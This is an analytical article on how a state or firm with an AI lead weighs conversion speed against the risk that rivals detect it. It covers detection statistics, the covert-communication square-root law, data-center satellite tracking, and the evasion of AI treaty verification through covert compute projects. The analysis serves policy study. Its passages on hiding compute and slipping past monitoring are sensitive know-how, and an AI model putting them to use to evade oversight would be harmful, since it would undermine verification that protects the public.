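# The tradeoff between conversion speed and detectability of an AI lead

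## The argument and its terms

The tradeoff between conversion speed and detectability is a strategic problem for any state or company that has better artificial intelligence (AI) than its rivals and wants to turn that advantage into factories, money or weapons. The argument is that the faster the leader builds, the more there is for rivals to see. The leader must therefore either slow down to stay hidden or accept that others will notice and may respond.

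The tradeoff arises because a state has to convert better AI into power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs as well as people on a wide variety of tasks, would not automatically make the United States or China dominant. The state would have to apply its AGI to particular valuable jobs, more cheaply than by other means, and sometimes that could prove unworkable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) summarizes a related point from people who doubt that AI will speed up the economy very much, which is that even the most brilliant idea still has to get through procurement and production. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* estimates that armies need years rather than months to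 turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Most of this work, which involves building, buying and hiring, happens where other people can see it.

### A state with a robot-factory AI

Suppose a state has an unreleased AI that can design and manage robot factories, and no other state has one as good. An *AI lead* is the margin, in months or in capability, by which one actor's best AI exceeds its rivals'. If the nearest rival needs 20 months to build an equal system, the lead is 20 months. The state has only this lead until it begins *conversion*, which means using the AI to gain industrial capacity, wealth or weapons, in this case by building factories.

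A natural measure of a conversion's pace is its *doubling time*, the time the converted capacity takes to double. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on how far automation could speed up physical production, uses the same measure for robots. Suppose the leader's factories double every 12 months at full speed, which is about the rate that Binder (2026) estimates for a fully automated economy in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. If the state wants eight times its starting capacity, it needs three doublings, which take three years.

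During those three years it leaves a *footprint*, which is everything about the conversion that an outsider could observe, such as construction, power use, purchases, hiring and tests. The footprint includes the computing that runs the AI, which analysts count in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. One H100 draws 700 watts, according to the treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A hundred thousand of them would draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Large data centers are visible in satellite images, and their waste heat usually gives them a distinctive thermal signature.

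Every large economy builds factories and data centers for ordinary reasons, so a footprint alone does not expose the leader. The *detection threshold* is the level of activity above which a rival can tell the conversion from ordinary activity. To stay below it, the leader may have to build more slowly than it could. The *speed tax* is the share of its growth rate that the leader gives up to stay hidden. A speed tax of one half stretches the doubling time from 12 months to 24, so the eightfold expansion takes six years instead of three.

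Suppose the leader builds openly, the first detectable sign appears in month 6, and the rival recognizes it in month 12. The project finishes in month 36, so the *warning time*, from detection in month 12 to completion, is 24 months. The rival debates its response until month 15 and has an effective one working by month 24. Its *reaction time*, which runs from the first detectable sign to the effective response and includes recognition, decision and execution, is therefore 18 months. The six months between the sign's appearance and its recognition count toward the reaction time but not the warning time. In this case the response still arrives a year before the project is complete.

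The *catch-up time* is how long the rival would take to reach the same AI capability and begin its own conversion if it never learned of the leader's conversion. If the rival needs 20 months to build the AI and another four to start on factories, the catch-up time is 24 months.

The largest potential gain from an AI lead is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a superiority large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals combined. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure other countries about its AI, describes an even more demanding standard, the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. It is doubtful that eight times as many robot factories would amount to either. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a view, drawn from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies,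 that AI is unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance because military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. This view is a reason to expect less from an AI lead, but also to think that conversion would decide the contest, since large numbers of drones have to be built in factories.

### Knowing of the lead, the conversion and its progress

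A rival may know that the leader has better AI, that the leader is converting that AI, or how far the conversion has got. It can know any one of these without the others, and each requires different evidence, but people often conflate them as "detection".

Advances in AI are hard to observe from outside. An analyst can count planes and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI offers nothing as easy to count, and that even the available tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often off target. Visible data centers help an analyst judge how much computing power a state has, but not what its models can do with it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes this argument against a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, under which states would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The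 proposal relies on monitoring chips, computing power and data centers, but new algorithms and architectures may matter as much and do not show up in photographs. CNAS allows that the arrival of AGI might be neither discrete nor observable.

Evidence of conversion, by contrast, consists of building sites, grid connections and orders for parts. A rival could see all of the leader's new factories and take them for industrial policy. It could also make the opposite mistake. An AI Frontiers article gives the example of Washington reading a Chinese stockpile of advanced chips as a surge toward superintelligence when China actually plans to build a national cloud computing service. The article warns that such a false alarm could set off sabotage and then retaliation.

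The rival most needs to know how far the leader's program has progressed, but it may learn this last. Without knowing this, the rival cannot work out its own warning time. In the robot-factory case, a rival that has correctly identified the program in month 12 still has to decide whether the leader is one doubling in or nearly done, which greatly affects how urgently the rival needs to act.

### Why a lead can stay hidden

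A hidden lead is possible because AI companies use models internally before they release them, and sometimes never release them. In 2026 the gap between internal use and public release became unusually easy to document. Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, according to the system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. The company considered the model a larger jump than most of its earlier releases. It then gave the model to only a small number of partners, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems on its own. Anthropic released the first model of the same class to the public, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, 15 weeks after internal use of Mythos Preview began, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 was a different model, and it passed riskier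 requests to a weaker one.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reported in October that OpenAI had published 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model, so outsiders could read the results but not use the model. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, by late November Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and people inside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, the gap between their internal and public models would last longer than a few weeks.

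Governments get a partial view. A California law requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Developers submit these summaries confidentially, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's emergency services office, so a foreign rival learns nothing from them.

The gap between a company's internal and public models does not directly measure its AI lead, because its rivals' internal models may be just as far ahead of their public ones. But the gap makes the lead hard to calculate, since outsiders can compare only released models. The same problem applies to foreign labs. The Cipher Brief quotes Carlos Perez, of the security firm TrustedSec, as saying that China operates non-public models and that outsiders have little idea what they can do.

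A second reason for caution is that the public learned about these models from documents and papers the companies published, or from employees who talked. More than two dozen people spoke to Mills. Secrets that this many people will discuss with a reporter are probably not safe from an intelligence service, and AI Frontiers describes security at American labs as shockingly lax. Even so, the same article says that senior officials from two American administrations professed surprise when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. So a state could plausibly hide an AI lead for months. The 2026 cases do not show that it could do so for years, or that it could hide a conversion at all, since none of them involved building anything like a chain of factories. Anthropic lists robotics, energy and weapons development among the fields where fast AI-driven research could upset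 the balance of power, and it judged that Mythos Preview could not yet cause that kind of acceleration.

### The five premises

An *open race* is the strategy of revealing the lead and converting at full speed. The argument that a leader should choose it over hiding has five premises:

1. Faster conversion leaves a larger footprint.
2. Hiding the footprint therefore costs speed.
3. Rivals who detect a conversion can respond in time to matter.
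4. The lead expires, so lost speed is costly.
5. Revealing the lead does not provoke a response worse than the delay.

The first three premises create the tradeoff. The first is plausible for robots, if only because output cannot grow much above its current trend until new factories open, as Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* observes. The "therefore" in the second premise depends on a further assumption. A bigger footprint forces the leader to slow down only if full-speed conversion would cross the detection threshold, and it might not in a very large economy full of ordinary construction. If either premise fails, the leader can convert at full speed undetected and faces no tradeoff.

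The third premise gives the leader a reason to avoid detection, since exposure would be harmless if rivals could detect the factories but do nothing useful before month 36. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a simulation study of how early AGI leads play out, provides some support for the premise, or at least suggests that early detection is valuable. In its simulations, a follower gets substantially higher returns from acting while the economic gap is still small than from trying to stop the leader later.

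But the tradeoff alone does not determine which side a leader should choose. A leader with unlimited time should accept the speed tax, finish in six years and avoid the trouble that detection would bring. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* describes a similar choice over secret military capabilities, where a state that conceals a capability protects its usefulness in war but gives up the political influence it could gain by revealing it. Here, a leader that chooses secrecy gives up growth instead, and that loss matters because of the fourth premise.

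The growth a leader loses by hiding depends on three quantities: the doubling time at full speed (*D*), the speed tax (*s*) and the catch-up time (*C*). By the time the rival starts converting, an undisturbed leader at full speed has multiplied its capacity by 2^(*C*/*D*), and a hidden leader by 2^((1−*s*)*C*/*D*). If *D* is 12 months, *C* is 24 months and *s* is one half, the full-speed leader has grown fourfold and the hidden leader twofold. The hidden leader has lost *sC*, or 12 months, of full-speed growth.

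The fourth premise could fail if the lead grew over time instead of expiring. In one regime of RAND's simulations, technology spreads and early leads shrink, while in the other, feedback makes even modest leads compound into extreme dominance. Two of the feedback mechanisms are deployment that generates learning data and profits that pay for more infrastructure. A leader that holds its AI back to stay hidden would presumably get less of both, so waiting would have a drawback even if leads compound.

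The fifth premise compares that 12-month loss with the time the leader would lose if exposed. Rivals who learn of the lead might speed up their own AI work, which shortens the catch-up time, or they might obstruct the leader's factories, which delays the conversion. If these two effects total less than *sC* months, the leader begins the contest with a bigger head start by racing openly than by hiding; if they total more, hiding is better. The comparison assumes that secrecy works for the whole 24 months, which favors hiding.

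Some responses do not fit on this scale, such as a *preventive attack*, which is an attack or act of sabotage meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It could end the conversion or start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states in an AGI race to consider both sabotage and military strikes. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that adversaries could even risk nuclear war to keep their sovereignty. If these accounts of how rivals would behave are right, the fifth premise is false and the argument for an open race fails, however large the speed tax.

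The third and fifth premises are also in tension, because the third requires rivals to be capable enough to be worth hiding from, while the fifth requires their response to be mild enough to be worth enduring. If the third is false, the dilemma disappears, but the leader should still race openly, and more confidently, since nobody can stop it. If the third is true, the advice depends on how much damage rivals can do. In the robot-factory case, racing openly still comes out ahead if the rivals' response delays the leader by six months, but not if it delays the leader by 18.

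## Whether faster conversion leaves a larger footprint

A leader that converts its AI faster has to build, buy and hire more each month. In the robot-factory case, a state whose factories double every 12 months adds about 6% to them each month, while a state slowed by a speed tax of one half adds about 3%. The gap widens because growth compounds. By month 36, the full-speed state has eight times its starting capacity and adds almost half of its original capacity every month. The slower state has less than three times its starting capacity and adds about 8% of the original amount. The full-speed state is then doing almost six times as much building work, although its growth rate is only twice as high.

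Haste can also require extra equipment. Some data centers use their own power plants to open sooner, according to *Methodology*, Epoch AI's guide to how it finds and measures data centers from public evidence. Almost all of these sites eventually connect to the grid as well, so outsiders can see two power supplies instead of one. On-site power can be conspicuous. In April 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had permits for only 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra turbines. The Federation does not give xAI's reason for installing them, so the case is better evidence that turbines can be counted from the air than that haste leads companies to install them.

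To notice a conversion, a rival has to distinguish it from ordinary fluctuations in output, power use and purchases, so more building does not guarantee detection. A fast conversion is easier to distinguish because it changes these more abruptly, and statisticians have worked out how much easier.

### How quickly a rival can recognize a change

Sequential detection is the branch of statistics that deals with a stream of readings whose source may change at an unknown moment. The observer wants to notice the change quickly without raising too many false alarms. In *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) mention uses from spotting bioterrorist attacks to tracking suspicious financial transactions.

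The standard procedure is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, devised by the statistician E. S. Page. For each new reading, the observer divides its probability if the change has happened by its probability if nothing has changed, then adds the logarithm of the result to a running total. The total rises when a reading fits the change better and falls when it fits normal conditions better, but it never drops below zero. The observer raises the alarm when the total crosses a set level. A higher level produces fewer false alarms but a slower response.

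Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, studied how well any such rule can do. In the form that Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, give for his result, the shortest achievable delay is approximately

log(*γ*) / *I*

where *γ* is the average time between false alarms and *I*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the readings after the change differ from those before it. The delay is an average, taken for the least favorable timing of the change.

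Suppose a rival tracks another country's monthly purchases of machine parts and will accept one false alarm a century, or every 1,200 months. The natural logarithm of 1,200 is about 7.1. If purchases follow a bell curve and the conversion raises them by one standard deviation, *I* is one half and the rival needs about 14 months to detect the change. If it raises them by two, *I* is 2 and the rival needs about three and a half months. Doubling the signal cuts the delay to a quarter because *I* grows with the square of the signal. These figures are rough, since the formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare.

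The same formula implies that an increase of only half a standard deviation would take nearly five years to recognize. Ramtin and colleagues show that the formula breaks down for much fainter changes, and that if a change is faint enough, a real alarm takes about as long to arrive as a false one, which makes the test useless. CUSUM also requires the observer to know what normal readings look like, which is hard when the country under observation is already in an investment boom.

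### The square-root law

Theorists have calculated how slowly someone must transmit a message to keep the transmission hidden. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) considers a sender, Alice, who transmits to Bob over a noisy channel while a warden, Willie, tries to detect whether she is transmitting. Willie doesn't need to read the message. Alice and Bob share a secret codebook, and Alice wants Willie to do barely better than guessing.

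They prove that in *n* uses of the channel, Alice can send information only in proportion to the square root of *n*. If she uses the channel 100 times as often, she can send ten times as much. If she tries to send more than this, then over a long enough period either Willie becomes practically certain to detect her or Bob can no longer read the message reliably.

The reason is that when Alice's signal is weak, the evidence Willie gets from each use is proportional to the square of her power, while the information Bob gets is proportional to her power. Willie's evidence adds up over *n* uses, so Alice has to reduce her power in proportion to 1/√*n* to keep the total constant. The total information Bob gets is then proportional to *n* × 1/√*n*, which is √*n*.

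If the same law held for factories, a leader that wanted to build twice as much in secret would need four times as long, so larger conversions would have to go much more slowly. But the law depends on what Willie knows. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) cites proofs that Alice can transmit at a constant rate indefinitely if Willie is uncertain how strong the background noise is. A rival is in a similar position, since nobody knows exactly how many factories another country would have built anyway. The square-root law therefore probably overstates how much an industrial leader would have to slow down.

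### A faster project is also a shorter one

The main objection to the first premise is that rivals have less time to find a fast project. A construction program that runs twice as fast may be easier to spot in any month, but it lasts half as many months. Whether it is easier to detect overall depends on how steeply visibility rises with speed.

Suppose a project has a fixed size *Q* and proceeds at speed *v*, measured in units of work per month, so it takes *Q*/*v* months. Suppose also that a rival's chance of detecting it in any month is *k* times *v* to the power *b*. The number *k* reflects how hard rivals look and how well they see. The number *b* is the steepness: if *b* is 1, doubling the speed doubles the monthly chance of detection, and if *b* is 2, doubling the speed quadruples it. The project's total exposure is the monthly chance multiplied by the number of months:

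*k* *v*^*b* × *Q*/*v* = *kQ* *v*^(*b*−1)

When the monthly chances of detection are small, the probability that a rival detects the project before it is complete is 1 − e^(−exposure). Speed raises this probability only if *b* exceeds 1. If *b* is less than 1, a rival is less likely to detect a faster project before it finishes, even though the project is more conspicuous each month.

The table starts from a project that a rival has a 50% chance of detecting and shows what happens if the leader halves or doubles the speed.

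| Steepness (*b*) | Half speed | Original speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 50% | 39% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 39% | 50% | 62% |
| 2 | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The claim that faster conversion leaves a larger footprint can therefore mean two things. Faster conversion gives a rival more to see each month whenever *b* is above zero, but it makes the rival more likely to find out before the work is done only if *b* is above 1. The tradeoff between speed and secrecy depends on this second, stronger claim. If *b* were 0.5, a leader would hide best by converting quickly, and the second premise, that hiding slows conversion, would be false.

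The same result holds for factories that multiply. If detection depends on the rate of building, total exposure varies with the growth rate to the power *b* − 1, just as it does with *v* for a project of fixed size. In an eightfold expansion, the last of the three doublings accounts for more than half of the total exposure if *b* is 1 and about three quarters if *b* is 2.

The square-root law corresponds to a *b* of 2. For a given risk of detection, the amount the leader can build in secret then grows with the square root of the time it takes. With a *b* of 1, taking longer doesn't let the leader hide any more, because the extra months of exposure cancel the benefit of being less conspicuous each month.

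This model makes an important simplification by using the same *b* at every speed. In practice, the risk could stay low until the conversion reaches the detection threshold and then rise abruptly. A leader just below the threshold would then face a very high *b* for any further acceleration, whatever the average *b* over the whole range.

### Leaks, images and purchasing records

Nobody has measured *b* for an AI conversion. The values below are judgments based on how each kind of evidence comes about.

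A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models each insider as having a small, independent chance of exposing the secret in any year. Grimes estimated that chance from three scandals that came out: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and the FBI's flawed forensic work. The estimates range from about 4 to about 245 in a million per person per year.

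In this model the risk depends almost entirely on person-years. A conversion that takes 10,000 people six years and one that takes 20,000 people three years both use 60,000 person-years. Both have about a 21% chance of leaking at Grimes's lowest estimate, and about a 95% chance or more at his highest. This also holds if the workforce changes in size, because *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) adds up the risk over time.

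If staff numbers rise in proportion to speed, *b* is about 1 for leaks and the leader's pace makes little difference. If AI does much of the extra work, staff numbers rise more slowly than speed and *b* is below 1. Careless hiring in a rushed program might raise *b*. A *b* between 0.5 and 1 seems most plausible for a conversion that relies heavily on automation.

Grimes's numbers are less reliable than the form of his model. He used only secrets that came out, which overstates how likely each person is to leak, but he counted whole organizations as insiders, which understates it. His insiders were also hiding misconduct, and engineers on a national program they believe in may be more discreet.

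For satellite images, *b* depends on how the leader speeds up. If it builds more sites of the same size at once, each site still spends the same number of months under construction, and *b* is about 1. If it builds larger sites, *b* is higher because each one stands out more. Finished sites lower *b*, because a completed factory looks the same however quickly the leader built it, and in a fast program it is in view for less time before the whole program is complete. A reasonable guess for *b* is 1 to 1.5 if the leader accelerates mainly by building larger sites.

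Evidence from purchasing and power statistics probably grows most steeply. When a rival knows the normal pattern well, the evidence grows with the square of the departure from it, as in the machine-parts example, so *b* is about 2. For small departures, *b* could be much lower if the rival doesn't know the pattern.

A real conversion would produce all of these traces together, and the effects of speed on them can cancel out. Suppose leaks with a *b* of 0.5 and images with a *b* of 1.5 each account for half of a project's exposure, and the overall chance of detection is 50%. Doubling the leader's speed raises that chance to only 52%. Halving it also raises the chance to 52%, because the additional leaks outweigh the benefit of smaller sites. Quadrupling it raises the chance to 58%. In a case like this, pace has little effect on whether rivals find out, and a leader that slowed down to hide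 would lose growth without becoming harder to detect.

### Four routes to power

The steepness also depends on what the leader converts its AI into, because industry, wealth, weapons and software leave quite different traces. The values of *b* in this table are again judgments.

| Route | What outsiders could see | How visibility rises with speed | Plausible *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Building sites, power lines, orders, hiring | Steeply, especially near the detection threshold | 1 to 2 |
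| Wealth | Price movements, unusual profits | Steeply, but from a low base in a large market | About 2 |
| Weapons | Tests, then deployed weapons | In jumps at testing and fielding | About 1 until mass production |
| Software and cyber | Chips, hiring, leaks | Very little until use | 0 to 1 |

### Industry: the evidence from data centers

Data centers are the best evidence on industrial footprints because researchers already search for them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify international AI agreements, treats satellites as reliable for detecting facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites may miss smaller facilities.

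Analysts can recognize large sites by several features. Epoch AI looks for cooling units outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. The largest sites, with hundreds of thousands of chips, use about as much power as a small city. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that transmission lines to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which need comparable amounts of power, are visible even in public satellite images.

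*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that inspectors might not reliably find worrying data centers, and recommends following the chips from the factory instead. One reason is that large data centers are common. The paper cites Pilz and Heim's estimate that about 500 worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. *How to Catch a GPU* gives the range from the same research as 335 to 1,325 and notes that this is probably an undercount. The United States alone also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some using up to 500 megawatts.

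These two assessments are compatible, because seeing a building is easier than knowing what it is for. A satellite can reliably photograph a 10-megawatt facility, but an analyst still has to pick it out from hundreds or thousands of similar ones. The detection threshold concerns this identification, so for a single site it is probably well above 10 megawatts unless the rival has another reason to be suspicious.

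Pilz and Heim's figures also allow a rough estimate of *b*. They put the number of data centers above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000, so a site 100 times larger has roughly 25 times fewer sites to blend in with. Suppose a leader can do a fixed amount of computing slowly at a small site or quickly at a large one. If a rival inspected sites of the right size at random, its monthly chance of finding the correct one would rise about 25-fold for a 100-fold increase in speed. That corresponds to a *b* of about 0.7, which is too low to make speed riskier overall. For *b* to exceed 1, large sites must also be easier to identify once inspected. Their power lines and cooling equipment suggest that they are, but the number of similar sites alone would not support the first premise.

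Public researchers have located a growing share of the world's AI computing. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported that 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered, or around 15%. *How to Catch a GPU* applies the 15% to a larger total of 20.2 million frontier chips. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of global deployed AI computing, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

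These percentages don't measure the chance of finding a secret site. Epoch AI prioritizes large facilities, its coverage is still mostly American, and it acknowledges that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power. Its searches often begin with news reports or company announcements, which a secret program would not provide. But an intelligence service has informants, intercepted communications and better satellites. The rise from 15% to 46% in about a year still suggests that *k*, the overall risk of detection, depends a lot on how hard people look.

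The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images good for tracking construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Its study of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, compared images with the developer's announcements. In October 2024 the developer, Khazna, said it would finish within 15 months, although most data centers take 18 to 30. In April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed that workers were still laying the foundations. The steel was nearing completion only around August. Once a rival has located a site, it can therefore use images to judge how far a conversion has got more accurately than it could from the owner's statements.

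Robot factories would probably be harder to identify than data centers of the same size. They lack the rows of chillers and generators that data centers have, and from above they may look like any other factory. But doubling a country's capacity every year would involve many sites, and the effects on power use, parts orders and hiring would show up in national statistics. So the industrial route probably has the strongest link between speed and detection, though the evidence from individual sites is mixed.

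### Wealth: the trader who buys slowly

A leader whose AI predicts markets better than anyone else's could convert that lead into money by trading. An investor with secret information faces the same choice between trading quickly and avoiding detection, which economists have studied for decades.

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a market in which one insider knows what an asset is worth and other people trade at random. The market makers who set the price see only the total of all orders, so the random trades camouflage the insider's. But market makers know an insider may be present, so they raise the price when buying is unusually heavy.

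Suppose an insider knows that a share selling for $100 is worth $110, and every 1,000 shares of extra buying raises the price by $1. If the insider buys 10,000 shares in one order, the price jumps to $110 and the insider makes no profit. The best single order is 5,000 shares at $105, which earns $25,000. Ten orders of 1,000 shares, at prices rising from $101 to $110, earn $45,000. This example keeps the price response fixed. In Kyle's model, market makers anticipate the insider's strategy and adjust to it, but the insider still trades gradually. When trading is continuous, the secret information enters the price at a constant rate, and by the end of trading the price reflects all of it.

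Kyle also found that if random trading doubles, the insider trades twice as much and earns twice the profit, with no effect on prices. A large trader can go unnoticed in a large market, as a large construction program can in a large economy. In the exposure model, more background activity lowers *k*.

The insider's patience depends on having no competition. *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition* (2011) describes a result by Holden and Subrahmanyam, who put two or more insiders with the same information into Kyle's model. These insiders trade aggressively from the start, because any who waited would lose profits to the others. An AI leader that suspects a rival has an equally good model would have the same reason to hurry, even if hurrying made it more visible.

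In Kyle's model, an insider who trades faster gets worse prices but faces no punishment. *Insider and stealth trading with dynamic legal risk* (Qiao and Xia, 2026) adds a regulator whose chance of catching the insider rises with the intensity of trading, as in the exposure model. The insider weighs that risk when deciding how much to trade. Near the end of the trading period, however, little time is left for prosecution, so the insider may trade more and more intensively. A leader close to completing its conversion could have a similar incentive to disregard its footprint.

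Some evidence suggests that real traders behave this way. In *Legal risk and insider trading*, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta studied 530 investigations by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and used two changes in expected penalties to test how illegal insiders respond to legal risk. When the risk was higher, insiders traded less aggressively and concentrated on more valuable tips, in a sense giving up speed to reduce their risk. However, they also traded earlier. The sample includes only people the authorities investigated, so it misses the traders who hid most successfully.

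The size of the markets also limits trading profits. A leader that wanted much more money would probably have to sell AI services, and its customers would then learn how good the AI was.

### Weapons: jumps at testing and fielding

A weapons program may go unnoticed for years and then become obvious in a day, because design work needs relatively few people and buildings, while a missile test or a deployed squadron is hard to miss. In that case, detectability depends more on the number of revealing events than on speed.

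Suppose a weapon needs five tests before it is ready, and each test has the same chance of revealing the program. A program that runs twice as fast tests twice as often but still needs only five tests, so *b* equals 1 and the total risk is the same at any pace. Speed would raise the risk only if a rushed program needed more tests, for example because engineers skipped some of the analysis and had more failures.

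If military strength depends on having large numbers of drones, however, the leader has to build drone factories, and moving faster then raises the visibility of the weapons route as steeply as that of the industrial route. The leader may be able to develop a new design with little risk of detection but not to mass-produce it unnoticed.

### Software and cyber: little to see before use

Software leaves the fewest physical traces. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programs because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centers, and it needs relatively few chips. A leader could use its existing data centers to run AI that finds flaws in other countries' computer systems.

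A rival would have to rely mainly on people and records. The same study suggests protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and financial intelligence about hiring and chip rentals. These sources depend on how many people and how much money a project involves. AI can speed up software work without adding many people or much money, so *b* could be close to zero. If it were, doubling the leader's speed would reduce the chance of detection before use from 50% to about 29%.

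The first premise is therefore probably false for software, at least in the sense that creates a tradeoff. Working at full speed can make the leader safer until it uses the software. A cyberattack may reveal the capability and its owner, although the victim can struggle to tell who was responsible. A leader that wants robots or drones also still needs factories, and will eventually have to start building where satellites can see.

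## What concealment costs in speed

Whether a leader will want to hide depends partly on how much hiding would slow its growth. It will often want to hide if that means giving up a tenth of its growth rate, but if it has to give up nine tenths, it has almost stopped converting. The best evidence on the size of the slowdown comes from one AI scenario and from the history of nuclear weapons programs.

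Let *f* be the leader's growth rate in hiding divided by the growth rate it could reach in the open. The speed tax is 1 − *f*, and the same work takes 1/*f* times as long. For the eightfold factory expansion that takes three years at full speed, this gives:

| *f* | Speed tax | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3 years |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3 years 4 months |
| 0.75 | 25% | 4 years |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6 years |
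| 0.25 | 75% | 12 years |
| 0.1 | 90% | 30 years |

The delay rises much faster than the tax. Raising the tax from 50% to 75% adds six years, and raising it from 75% to 90% adds another 18. When the tax is high, a small error in estimating it therefore leads to a large error in the estimated completion date.

Measuring *f* directly would require watching the same state do the same work twice, once openly and once in secret. That has never happened, so every estimate depends on a guess about how fast a hidden project would have gone without concealment. Completion times also leave out the hidden projects that never finished, which may be the ones that concealment slowed the most.

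### Where the tax comes from

Concealment most obviously slows a conversion by limiting its scale. If a project has a fixed size and the leader can hide only a tenth of the workforce and machinery, the work takes about ten times as long, so longer projects are delayed more. If the leader only has to start small and can then use factories to build more factories, the delay is fixed. Suppose it starts with a tenth of the capacity it could have used openly, and that capacity still doubles every 12 months. It needs about 3.3 extra doublings to catch up with where it would have been, so an expansion that would have taken three years takes 6.3, a speed tax of 53%. A 64-fold expansion, which would have taken six years, is also delayed by 3.3 years, so the tax is only 36%.

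Secrecy also keeps people from knowing what their project is for, so they can't spot mistakes in other people's work or suggest a better way to do their own. In *Los Alamos from Below*, a 1975 talk about his work on the atomic bomb, the physicist Richard Feynman said his computing group solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers meant. After the laboratory got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. Taken literally, these figures give an *f* of one ninth. But the group also reorganized its work during those three months, so ignorance can't account for the whole difference, and the example concerns a few young technicians rather than a national program.

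A hidden project may also have to use inferior technology because the best equipment comes from foreign suppliers who would ask questions. For the same reason, it loses access to trade, capital and recruits. One reader of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that AI progress depends on money, and that investors are unlikely to keep supplying it unless wide use of the AI gives them a return. A government can fund the project with taxes instead, but it would struggle to replace a foreign supplier that makes the only suitable machine.

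These slowdowns may or may not compound. Suppose smaller scale alone would give an *f* of 0.5, divided knowledge 0.9, inferior technology 0.7 and lost trade 0.8. If each slows the work independently, the fractions multiply to about 0.25, which is a tax of 75%. If the project has a single bottleneck, only the worst slowdown counts and the tax is 50%. For example, a small project may not need many recruits, so difficulty recruiting may not slow it further. The three-year expansion would then take between six and 12 years, and knowing the size of each slowdown would not be enough to narrow that range.

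### A hidden AI project under a treaty

The most detailed estimate for AI comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way) until 2040. They make all AI research public and accept that each side could destroy the other's computing. The AI Futures Project presents this as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and expects superintelligence in 2030 if the two governments do nothing.

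In one branch of the scenario, China signs the agreement but runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort, beginning a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This range is an 80% confidence interval and assumes competent US enforcement. To win, the project would have to stay undetected and progress fast enough. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10% and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile.

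The project's size is plausible by today's standards. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's AI computing. Many smuggled chips presumably do ordinary commercial work rather than serve a secret project, but the estimate shows that half a million could escape export controls. Inspections under a treaty would presumably be stricter.

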